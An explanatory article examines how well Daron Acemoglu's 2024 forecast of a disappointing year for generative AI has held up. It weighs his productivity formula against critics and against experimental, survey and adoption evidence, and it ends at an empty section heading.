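# Daron Acemoglu's 2024 prediction of a "Great AI Disappointment" and how it has held up

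## What Acemoglu predicted in January 2024

Daron Acemoglu is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson and James Robinson. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024) describes his research as ranging from models of how innovations spread to studies of how robots affect jobs.

In January 2024, nine months before the prize, Acemoglu published an opinion article in the technology magazine Wired about generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content on request. The research centre he co-directs summarised his argument in a short notice, MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *Get Ready for the Great AI Disappointment* (2024). He argued that the technology was impressive, but that the hype of 2023 had run ahead of it and its shortcomings would dominate the coming year.

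### What people expected in 2023

Acemoglu was responding to a year of very large promises about AI. The Signal's *‘More profound than fire’* (2023) recounted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had long maintained that AI would affect humanity more deeply than electricity or even fire, and that OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought such talk to the general public. *Generative A.I. could add $4.4 trillion to the global economy* (Gordon and Murray, 2023) reported in June 2023 that the technology had caught the attention of nearly every company, but that many still did not know what to do with it.

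One of the big numbers came from the bank Goldman Sachs, where Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) estimated in March 2023 that AI could eventually raise annual global GDP by 7% if it delivered on its promise. Their paper, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, based the estimate on a count of exposed tasks, meaning work tasks that AI could in principle do or substantially speed up. The economists examined the tasks in more than 900 occupations and judged about two thirds of US occupations to be exposed to some degree, according to Goldman Sachs' *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*. Within those occupations, they thought AI could take over between a quarter and a half of the workload. They estimated that AI could add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade. That would more than double US productivity growth,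 which was 1.3% a year in the decade to 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Says AI Will Spur US Productivity Jump, Global Growth*.

The consultancy McKinsey followed in June with *The economic potential of generative AI*, which valued 63 business uses at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. The United Kingdom's 2021 output falls within that range. The report's productivity estimate was much more modest. Generative AI alone would add between 0.1% and 0.6% a year to labour productivity growth through 2040, or 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points when combined with all other automation technologies.

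Goldman and McKinsey forecast labour productivity, while the estimate Acemoglu published later in 2024 is for total factor productivity (TFP), so part of the gap between their numbers comes from using different measures. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. TFP growth is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. If a firm buys its staff better machines, output per hour goes up, but TFP goes up only if output grows by more than the extra capital accounts for.

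Neither forecast promised much for 2024. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* puts the first measurable effect on American output in that year, and The National (2023) reported in October 2023 that the bank expected a boost of no more than 0.1 percentage points before then. Someone who believed Goldman's forecast would therefore also have expected no productivity surge in 2024. Acemoglu was disagreeing with the general optimism about AI, which others had also questioned. The research firm Gartner had already ranked generative AI top for "inflated expectations" in August 2023. A week after the Wired article, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind and not a sceptic, wondered at Davos whether AI had reached "peak hype" (Daniel, 2024, *DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman warns AI is a ‘fundamentally labor replacing’ tool*).

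### The claims and how to score them

Neither MIT's summaries nor Daniel's account of the article includes a numerical forecast of productivity or revenue, so the prediction has to be judged on its wording.

The mildest claim is that expectations for generative AI would need recalibrating during the year, as MIT News put it. Nothing could refute this literally, because expectations can need lowering even while they rise. A testable version is that people would actually lower their expectations. That would be right if, by the end of 2024, investors were paying less for AI companies, forecasters had cut their estimates and managers had trimmed their plans, and wrong if all three had moved the other way. The three could also move in different directions, and the summaries do not specify whose expectations Acemoglu meant.

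Acemoglu also expected the year's setbacks to be "more memorable", in the words that Daniel quotes, because the hype had so far exceeded what the technology could do. This presumably means more memorable than the successes, but it is unclear to whom. A newspaper reader might remember a chatbot's blunder, while a programmer might remember the first time a model fixed a bug. A survey in early 2025 asking people what they recalled of AI in the previous year could have settled the question, and so perhaps could a count of news stories, if both sides had agreed on the method in advance. Without something like that, the claim is nearly impossible to score, because an admirer and a critic of AI can each say they were right.

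The claim about hallucinations is much firmer. Acemoglu said there was "no quick fix" for these false statements that generative AI systems present as fact, and Daniel reports that he expected them to cause many problems in the coming years. His prediction would be wrong if a method released in 2024 reduced the error rate to that of a careful human worker across ordinary uses, and right if the leading systems still invented facts often enough at the end of the year that businesses had to check their output. Some results would be harder to judge, since halving the error rate would be real progress but not a fix, though most people would recognize a fix.

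This claim also drew an immediate reply. On 10 January, the day Fortune gives for the Wired article, the AI newsletter The Intelligist published *Why 2024 might see the AI bubble burst* (Joaquin, 2024), whose full headline went on to disagree. Joaquin granted that Acemoglu might be right about quick fixes, but objected that Acemoglu underestimated developers, especially those working on open-source models, who would go to the root of the problem and try new frameworks that did not have it. Joaquin added that AI was already streamlining work and making scientific discoveries. This does not rebut Acemoglu's claim, at least for 2024, because "no quick fix" allows for a new framework that takes several years to build, and Joaquin gave no date. It is a better argument against anyone who took Acemoglu to mean that the problem was permanent.

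Acemoglu's central claim was that many companies would adopt generative AI in 2024, and that it would displace workers but fail "to deliver huge productivity improvements". He calls this combination so-so automation, meaning automation that replaces workers but does the task only slightly better or more cheaply than they did. Surveys of firms can test the claim about adoption, employment in the most exposed occupations can test the one about displacement, and output per hour can test the one about productivity. All three have to hold, and displacement looks like the riskiest. If companies adopted the technology, saved little and dismissed hardly anyone, Acemoglu would have been right that the year would disappoint but wrong that so-so automation would be the reason.

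Acemoglu's January claim about "many companies" is easy to meet. By August, he was writing in *Markets have overestimated AI-driven productivity gains, says MIT economist* (Acemoglu, 2024) that only "a very tiny percentage" of US companies were using AI. Both statements can be true, since a tiny share of all US companies is still a lot of companies, but on that reading the January claim could hardly have been wrong.

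"Huge" is even vaguer. Goldman's extra 1.5 points a year would surely qualify. So would a repeat of the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, when US output per hour rose by roughly 3% a year. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, describes that boom as the only such burst since the slowdown of the 1970s. Acemoglu's August article suggests a third yardstick, the TFP growth of about 2% a year that America enjoyed from the 1950s to the early 1970s, against about 0.5% since the 1980s. By any of these measures, if AI added two or three tenths of a point to productivity growth in a year, the effect would not be huge, and Acemoglu could claim to have been right. An optimist could call the same year a strong start for a technology that had only just reached the market. The prediction would have clearly failed only if AI had raised productivity growth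 by something like a full point in 2024, which hardly anyone was forecasting.

Joaquin also reports a prediction that AI would lead people to use technology more, which would harm their mental health. To test this, one would have to separate AI's effects from those of phones and social media, and the newsletter's summary includes no measure for doing so.

### The forecast about regulation

According to Joaquin's newsletter, Acemoglu also described regulation as severely behind and saw no meaningful progress in sight. The record of 2024 is complete enough to settle whether this prediction was right.

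He was right about Washington. Members of Congress proposed 221 bills on AI in 2024, up from 171 the year before, and passed four, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). No federal law established broad powers to regulate the development or use of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Congress mostly produced advice. A Senate working group published a policy roadmap in May, and a House task force published 89 recommendations in December. President Biden's executive order, which required developers of certain powerful models to report on their training and testing, was issued in October 2023, before the Wired article, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. A year later, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that no federal legislation regulating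 AI had passed.

Few of the 59 AI-related federal regulations that Stanford HAI counted in 2024 regulate AI as such, although the total was more than double the 25 of 2023. The count comes from a keyword search for "artificial intelligence" in the government's official register, so it includes export controls on chip-making equipment and a Federal Election Commission notice explaining that existing election law is neutral about technology.

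The forecast is harder to judge for the states. They passed 131 AI-related laws in 2024, up from 49 in 2023. California required developers of generative AI to mark their systems' output and disclose what data they train on, but its governor vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models test them before release. A federal judge temporarily blocked another new California law, on election deepfakes, two weeks after the governor signed it. Colorado went furthest, with a May 2024 law that gave developers and users of high-risk systems a duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In December 2024 that law would have counted as progress, but in May 2026 the state repealed it and replaced it with a narrower one, due to start in January 2027. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) notes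 that the original will never take effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the replacement concentrates on transparency and consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions about people.

The forecast was mostly right for the United States, with California's disclosure rules as the main exception. But Joaquin's summary doesn't limit it to the United States, and in March 2024 the European Parliament passed the EU AI Act, a broad law that bans some uses of AI and sets requirements of varying strictness for others. If Acemoglu meant the whole world, he was wrong within ten weeks. He may well have meant only the United States, since the EU had reached a provisional agreement on the law a month before he wrote.

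### What he added later in 2024

Acemoglu is now at least as well known for warning that the AI industry is wasting its money, but he gave that warning after the January article. Joaquin's newsletter headline mentioned a bursting bubble, but none of the summaries from the newsletter, MIT and Fortune attributes a claim about wasted investment to the article. The article therefore shouldn't be judged on what happened to AI spending.

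Acemoglu made the argument in full in the Fortune article of 6 August, published the day after a sharp fall in share prices. He estimated that AI would raise TFP by only about 0.66% over ten years, and argued that even this gain could be lost to hype. He warned that executives under pressure to keep up with their peers would automate processes they should have left alone, and that technology companies would pour money and energy into ever bigger models. Meanwhile, the industry would neglect what he considers the real promise of AI, giving electricians, nurses and teachers better information for solving problems at work. He conceded "a huge degree of uncertainty", and allowed that models might improve enormously within a few years or transform science, though he did not think this likely. He was less careful when he cited McKinsey as forecasting 3 to 4 extra points of annual GDP growth. McKinsey's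 range for generative AI alone tops out at 0.6 points of productivity growth, and its range for all automation together tops out at 3.4.

By September he was basing his case on revenue. He argued in an interview published as The Signal's *The big spend* that chatbots and other AI products did not earn enough to cover the investment behind them and were unlikely to do so soon.

Acemoglu then gave an interview to Bloomberg, which TechCentral republished on 2 October. He insisted that he was no AI pessimist, but said that "a lot of money is going to get wasted." He described three scenarios for the boom. In the mildest, the hype cools slowly and companies invest in modest uses. In the second, the frenzy builds "for another year or so" and ends in a crash of technology shares that leaves investors, executives and students disillusioned. In the worst, the frenzy continues unchecked for years while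 companies cut jobs and spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI without knowing what they want it for, then scramble to rehire people when the technology fails. He thought some mixture of the second and third scenarios was the most likely.

In August Acemoglu wrote that the hype would probably go on for a while, and in October that fear of missing out was too strong for it to slow any time soon. If so, the recalibration he had predicted in January for 2024 was not happening, at least among the people funding AI. The October paths are harder to score than the January claims. The crash has a rough date, late 2025, and capital expenditure (a company's spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) would show whether the boom continued past then. But a mixture of a crash within about a year and a mania lasting several years fits almost any sequence of events except a soft landing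 or a boom that pays off.

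## The economic model behind the forecast of small gains

Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo set out the idea of so-so automation in 2019. When a machine takes over a task, the worker loses all the pay for it, but the economy gains only the difference between the worker's cost and the machine's.

### How automation can displace workers and save little

Suppose an insurer pays a clerk $100 to process a batch of claims, and software can do it for $95. The insurer has a reason to switch because it saves $5, but the clerk loses $100 of work. If the software costs $40 instead, the insurer saves $60, so the productivity gain is twelve times larger for the same displacement. To save $60 with the $95 software, the insurer would have to automate twelve batches, displacing $1,200 of work.

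The size of the saving also matters to workers, because some of the money saved pays for work elsewhere. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) include this effect in a model of the whole economy in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's in-house institute. In the model, automating a task moves its entire wage bill to the owners of capital, however little it saves. If the saving is small and new capital is slow to arrive, the average wage can be lower than it would have been without AI. But with their preferred assumption about capital, the average wage rises in every scenario they run.

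Acemoglu's standard example is the call centre. According to MIT, automated systems there are not always more productive than people, but they cost firms less.

### How Acemoglu reached 0.66%

Acemoglu (2025) quantified the argument in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he had circulated as a draft in April 2024, three months after the Wired article. The paper uses Hulten's theorem, a standard result in growth accounting. Under this theorem, if the cost of some tasks falls, economy-wide productivity rises by roughly the percentage saved multiplied by those tasks' share of GDP.

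Acemoglu starts with exposed tasks, which he puts at 20% of GDP. Firms won't automate all of them, because in many cases AI would cost more than it saves, so he assumes that 23% will be profitable to automate within ten years. That leaves 4.6% of GDP. On those tasks AI saves an average of 27% of labour costs. But tasks also use buildings and equipment, which AI does not make cheaper, so he multiplies by labour's share of the cost, 53.5%, and gets a total saving of about 14.4%. A saving of 14.4% on 4.6% of GDP comes to 0.66%:

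0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

That is the TFP gain for the whole decade, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post about the April draft, quotes an upper limit of 0.71% instead. The difference probably comes from the labour share, since a share of 57% gives almost exactly 0.71%.

Acemoglu took the first three inputs from other people's research. According to MIT, the 20% comes from a 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania, and the 27% draws on early experiments with AI at work. The 23% looks like the weakest input because it comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images), and there is no obvious reason the same share should hold for a chatbot that a firm can rent by the month.

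Acemoglu thought even 0.66% was probably too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He calls a task hard if the right decision depends on a lot of context and there is no objective measure of success. Savings on hard tasks should be smaller, so his lower estimate is about 0.55% over a decade. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, still attributed that figure to him in June 2026. With the other inputs unchanged, lowering the estimate from 0.66% to 0.55% requires reducing the average saving from 27% to about 22%.

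His estimate for GDP is higher, at 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, because firms invest more when AI makes capital more useful. For example, in the modest scenario in the paper by Korinek and colleagues, TFP rises by 0.7% and the capital stock by 2.3%. Capital earns 40% of income, so the extra capital adds about 0.9% to output, bringing the total increase to 1.6%.

Acemoglu's GDP figure also allows a fairer comparison with Goldman's forecast. If hours worked do not change, a GDP gain of 1.1% to 1.6% over a decade means 0.11 to 0.16 extra percentage points of labour productivity growth a year, compared with Goldman's 1.5. Goldman's forecast is therefore roughly ten times his, though it appears more than twenty times as large when compared with his TFP figure. His forecast is at the bottom of McKinsey's range for generative AI alone.

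### Ten times the gain from the same formula

Within months, the French economists Aghion and Bunel (2024) ran Acemoglu's formula with inputs based on their own reading of the research. *AI and Growth* reports a gain ten times as large as his. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists both sets of inputs and lets visitors try their own. The last column below shows what Acemoglu's 0.66% becomes if only that row's input changes.

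| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's result with this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | |

Most of the gap comes from the first two rows, where the estimates differ by a combined factor of 6.5. Acemoglu expects AI to take over or speed up tasks worth 4.6% of GDP, while Aghion and Bunel expect 30%. They disagree much less about how much AI saves once a firm uses it. Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with past technological revolutions, without using the formula, and got 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year.

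The 0.66% estimate therefore fits poorly with the op-ed's claim about so-so automation. With a 27% saving, the insurer's software would cost $73, which is a decent improvement. The total is small mainly because AI affects so few tasks. The formula would give the same 0.66% if firms automated every exposed task and saved only about 6% on each. That would be so-so automation, and it would affect more than four times as much work. Acemoglu's actual inputs suggest small productivity gains and fairly little displacement.

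### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues use a closely related formula with three sets of inputs. They call the results scenarios, assign them no probabilities, and compare each with an economy without AI.

| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
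| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario comes close to Acemoglu's estimate, but in six years instead of ten. Displacement is small, with employment in office, professional, managerial and sales jobs falling by 0.5% between mid-2026 and 2030. In the extreme scenario it falls by 21.5% while GDP rises sharply, so displacement and productivity rise together in this model. The proportion of AI use that replaces workers has no direct effect on TFP, which depends only on how much AI is used and how much it saves. It does affect how income is divided. Labour's share of national income falls from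 60% to 59.4% in the modest scenario and to 45.2% in the extreme one.

The authors also asked 10,980 American adults similar questions in August 2026. Feeding the median answers into the model gave a result close to the substantial scenario. But about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on tasks suited to it, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half.

The model's three scenarios give nearly the same results until mid-2026. At that point AI performs about 1.4% of the economy's work in all three, which by the formula has raised TFP by between 0.25% and 0.4%. All three start in 2024, before the use of language models had spread, so they can't be used to tell whether that year disappointed. A weak 2024 is compatible with the extreme scenario, and Acemoglu's forecast for that year could be right even if his 0.66% turns out far too low.

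### Better models and the 20% forecast

An obvious objection to the 0.66% is that its inputs describe the AI of 2023. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested how much newer models help. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks typical of their professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract. Merali randomly assigned each of them one of 13 language models or no AI. The average task took about 26 minutes and paid $15, or $30 if an expert rated the work at least five out of seven.

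With any of the models, people's basic earnings per minute rose by 81%, and the quality of their work improved. Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. The benefits were much smaller when a task involved several steps in other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. For those tasks, the yearly improvement was 4.8%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But participants had only a chat window with few tools, so the experiment is poor evidence about the AI agents of late 2026.

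Merali then extended the trend. After five more years of 8% improvements, a worker with AI would be about 2.75 times as productive as one without, a gain of 175%. Taking that midpoint as the average for the decade, Merali put it into Acemoglu's formula, with 19.9% of tasks exposed and a labour share of 57%:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 19.9%

This is about thirty times Acemoglu's figure, and two choices explain much of the difference. Merali left out the 23% filter, arguing that running the models costs almost nothing compared with professional wages. That seems fair for the price of the software, but firms also have to reorganise work, check the output and train staff. Merali also used a 175% increase in speed where Acemoglu used a 27% cost saving, which is harder to defend because a cost saving can't exceed 100%. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast cuts the labour cost of a task by 64%. With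 64% in place of 175%, the formula gives about 7%, and restoring the 23% filter lowers that to 1.7%.

The same conversion can test the objection that Acemoglu's inputs are outdated. An 81% rise in output per minute is a saving of about 45%. Replacing the 27% in his formula with 45%, and changing nothing else, raises his estimate from 0.66% to 1.1%, so better performance on the same tasks is not enough to overturn his conclusion. The objection is stronger against the 20% and 23% figures, because newer models can do more kinds of work and more of that work is profitable to automate.

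Another of Merali's findings supports the sceptics' view. On analytical tasks, the best models working alone averaged grades above 6 out of 7. People using AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used, so those with the strongest models were apparently making the output worse.

### New tasks and faster science

Acemoglu's calculation counts savings on work that people already do. It leaves out entirely new tasks, which he considers the most promising route to large gains. Lichtenberg reports that Acemoglu wants AI to let workers do things they could not do before, and that he gives podcasts as an example of something new that expanded the demand for news. His broader framework allows for other benefits. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of the paper, lists four channels in that framework, including AI that complements workers in their tasks. But he doubts that such uses will appear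 unless the industry works on them, and in late 2024 he told MIT that nobody yet knew where the new tasks would come from. Given that uncertainty, it is reasonable to leave them out of the estimate, but the estimate will be a poor guide if they do appear.

Science is the other big omission. Acemoglu's paper explicitly excludes the use of AI to predict the shapes of proteins, which won other researchers a Nobel prize in 2024. *Ignore the doomsayers*, a later opinion piece by Aghion and Bunel, treats automating the production of ideas as a separate channel from automating the production of goods and services. The distinction matters because a cheaper way of doing existing work raises output once, while more inventions could keep raising it. *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, by Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), compares the first kind of gain to the light bulb, which lifted productivity growth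 only until everyone had one. The paper treats AI's effect on innovation as a crucial open question.

Even if AI speeds up science, the benefit may take a long time to reach GDP. Korinek and colleagues include research in their model, and in their extreme scenario it adds only 0.61% to the stock of useful ideas by 2030. Physical work such as experiments slows research, and new ideas take decades to build up. The authors think their figure is probably too low because they leave out some ways AI research could speed up AI itself.

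A less familiar objection concerns so-so automation. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) studied past automation in key sectors of the US economy and found that, task for task, the productivity of machines had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. They argue that the main benefit of automation is that it moves work to machines, which keep improving. If the clerk still costs $100 and the $95 software gets 3% cheaper each year, the software will cost about $70 after ten years. The switch would then save $30 instead of the initial $5, and a calculation that assumes a fixed saving would miss most of that.

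### Whether huge gains need AGI

Acemoglu had heard most of these objections by June 2026 and had barely changed his view. He told Fortune that only about 5% of tasks would be profitable to automate in the near term. For huge productivity gains, he said, "we really, really need something close to AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across nearly all intellectual work. Lichtenberg reports that Acemoglu thought AGI was not close because current models could not judge the mood of a room or make non-obvious connections across fields, and failed where human judgement mattered most.

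His formula partly supports him. If AI were free and firms used it for every exposed task, with those tasks making up 20% of GDP, TFP would still rise by only 10.7% over ten years, or about one point a year. A much larger gain would require AI to be able to do far more than a fifth of the economy's work. But on Aghion and Bunel's reading, 60% of GDP is already exposed, and their estimated gain of 6.8% doesn't require anything like AGI. In the extreme scenario, the gain reaches 13.4% with AI doing about half of today's cognitive work and no advances in robots. Whether that counts as "close to AGI" depends partly on how AGI is defined.

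His description of the models has held up less well. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-found solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That makes it hard to maintain that models can't make non-obvious connections, at least in mathematics. But mathematics is an easy task in Acemoglu's sense, however hard people find it, because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can check it. A manager deciding whom to promote has no such check. The result is therefore strong evidence against his view of what AI can do, but much weaker evidence against his estimate of how much it will save ordinary firms.

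Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, cited the Navier–Stokes result as a sign that an explosion in AI's capabilities had already begun. They still consider annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. Even that would be massive, since an economy growing at 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years. Double-digit growth, they argue, requires five conditions to hold together. First, automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy. Second, people have to keep spending on the things it makes cheap. Third, firms need customers for the extra output and a reason to invest. Fourth, AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much of the value. Fifth, AI has to automate research well enough to make technological progress accelerate dramatically.

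The condition about spending is perhaps the least intuitive. If AI makes legal documents almost free, people will spend more on housing, care and other things that AI has not made cheap, rather than buy a thousand times as many documents. Slow progress in those areas will then hold back the whole economy. Other modellers expect weaker constraints on growth. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes simulations in which growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated just 30% of useful tasks.

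Moll and Imas disagree with Acemoglu on the numbers. Growth of 4% to 5% would be two or three points above today's rate, more than ten times the boost he expects. They have bet money that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They would win even if annual growth reached 12%, so the bet tests only the most extreme forecasts.

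## What experiments, surveys and job data show

### Experiments with workers

Generative AI was already making some workers more productive when Acemoglu predicted a disappointment. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, which allowed a comparison between agents who had it and agents still waiting for it. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and weaker agents became faster and better. The most experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The first version of the paper came out in April 2023, nine months before the Wired article.

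Customer support is Acemoglu's standard example of so-so automation, but here the software helped agents instead of replacing them. Customers also became more polite and asked for a manager less often. These results don't show whether the employer later hired fewer agents, which is what matters for his claim about displacement.

Researchers have studied software developers even more closely. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui and colleagues combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave a random subset of developers a tool that suggests code. Across 4,867 developers, those using the tool completed 26% more tasks. The standard error is 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues tested Google's own AI tools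 on 96 of its engineers that summer. They estimated that AI cut the time for one complex task by about 21%, again with a wide margin of error.

The best-known trial found instead that developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran with 16 developers. They brought 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

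Sixteen people is a small sample. They also knew their code extremely well, so the slowdown may not apply to a junior programmer on an unfamiliar project. The gap between their beliefs and their measured times is probably the more useful finding, because much of the other evidence on AI and productivity consists of people estimating their own gains.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reported in February that ten developers from the original study took 18% less time with AI and 47 new developers took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR suspects that the true speed-up is bigger, because 30% to 50% of the developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR considers the design unreliable and plans to change it.

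In a more recent experiment with people outside firms, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) paid 1,174 Argentine adults to answer an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem from several documents. A random subset could use an AI assistant, which raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants and by 0.83 among more educated ones, closing about three quarters of the gap between the two groups. Participants who had used AI did no worse than the others on follow-up questions without it. But the exercise took 21 minutes and everything needed to solve it was on the screen, so it is the kind of task Acemoglu calls easy.

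### From faster workers to more productive firms

A randomised trial can show that AI caused a gain on the tasks tested, but the employer may gain much less overall. Suppose a programmer spends 15 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI cuts that time by a fifth. That saves three hours, or 7.5% of the week. If the programmer then spends those hours waiting for a colleague to review the code, the firm has gained nothing yet.

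People also change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of added value were 1.4 to 2 times. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a very long time by hand and was never very important. The value estimates may also be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions, found public output from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

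The same shrinkage appears inside AI companies. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. That would be an enormous gain, and some METR colleagues disagree with the estimate. But even on Kwa's optimistic assumptions, research output grew less than the amount of code.

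Management also affects how much AI helps. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) argue in *Position* that AI does little for an organisation whose targets reward things AI is bad at, or whose AI specialists sit several layers away from the people doing the work. The argument is theoretical, but it fits what executives told Peck (2026) in *AI's anti-change agents*, that most companies have given workers AI tools but not yet worked out what to do next. The most direct test is to measure profits instead of tasks. Cruces and colleagues cite a field experiment that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser and found no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained, while those who had been struggling lost.

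### How many companies adopted it

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a rotating sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The earliest figure in the table below comes from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), and the next two come from Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group. The later ones come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

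| Period | What the question covered | Share of US businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Start of 2024 | Producing goods or services | 4.6% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| Early May 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |
| Early October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |

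The jump in November 2025 comes from the new wording, so the column does not show one continuous rise. There may soon be another break in the series, because since 19 October 2026 the questionnaire has asked about "Super Intelligence", following an executive order (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

AI adoption rose modestly in 2024. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that adoption grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, which implies a rate of about 6% in September 2024. The United States has roughly six million businesses with employees, so 6% is about 360,000 companies, enough for the phrase "many companies" to be accurate.

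Counting businesses understates how much of the economy uses AI, because most businesses are tiny. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Willison calculates that about 41% of businesses with at least 250 employees were using AI by October 2026.

Other surveys produce much higher numbers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses paying for AI above half in September 2026, apparently using data from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers may well be keener on new software than the average business. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of the firms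 used AI. They also note that recent estimates of adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. The Census series is the best of these for testing the January claim because it is nationally representative and covers 2024 with unchanged wording.

Workers adopted generative AI faster than their employers. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* reports that 45% of American adults were using it in August 2024, including at home, according to a national survey run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Allen reports from the same survey that about 41% of workers were using it for their jobs by November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports that a Gallup poll in February 2026 put the share at half, though only 28% used it daily or weekly. Much of the use in 2024 must have been people trying a chatbot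 on their own initiative, which a survey of business owners would easily miss.

The time savings from AI are small but growing. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, estimate them at 1.6% of all work hours in early 2025 and 2.2% a year later. In a 40-hour week, 2.2% is about 52 minutes, averaged over all workers, including those who never use AI. If all of that time became extra output, the gain would already exceed the 0.66% Acemoglu predicted for a whole decade. But workers reported these savings themselves, and they may spend the saved time on other things.

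### What firms say about productivity

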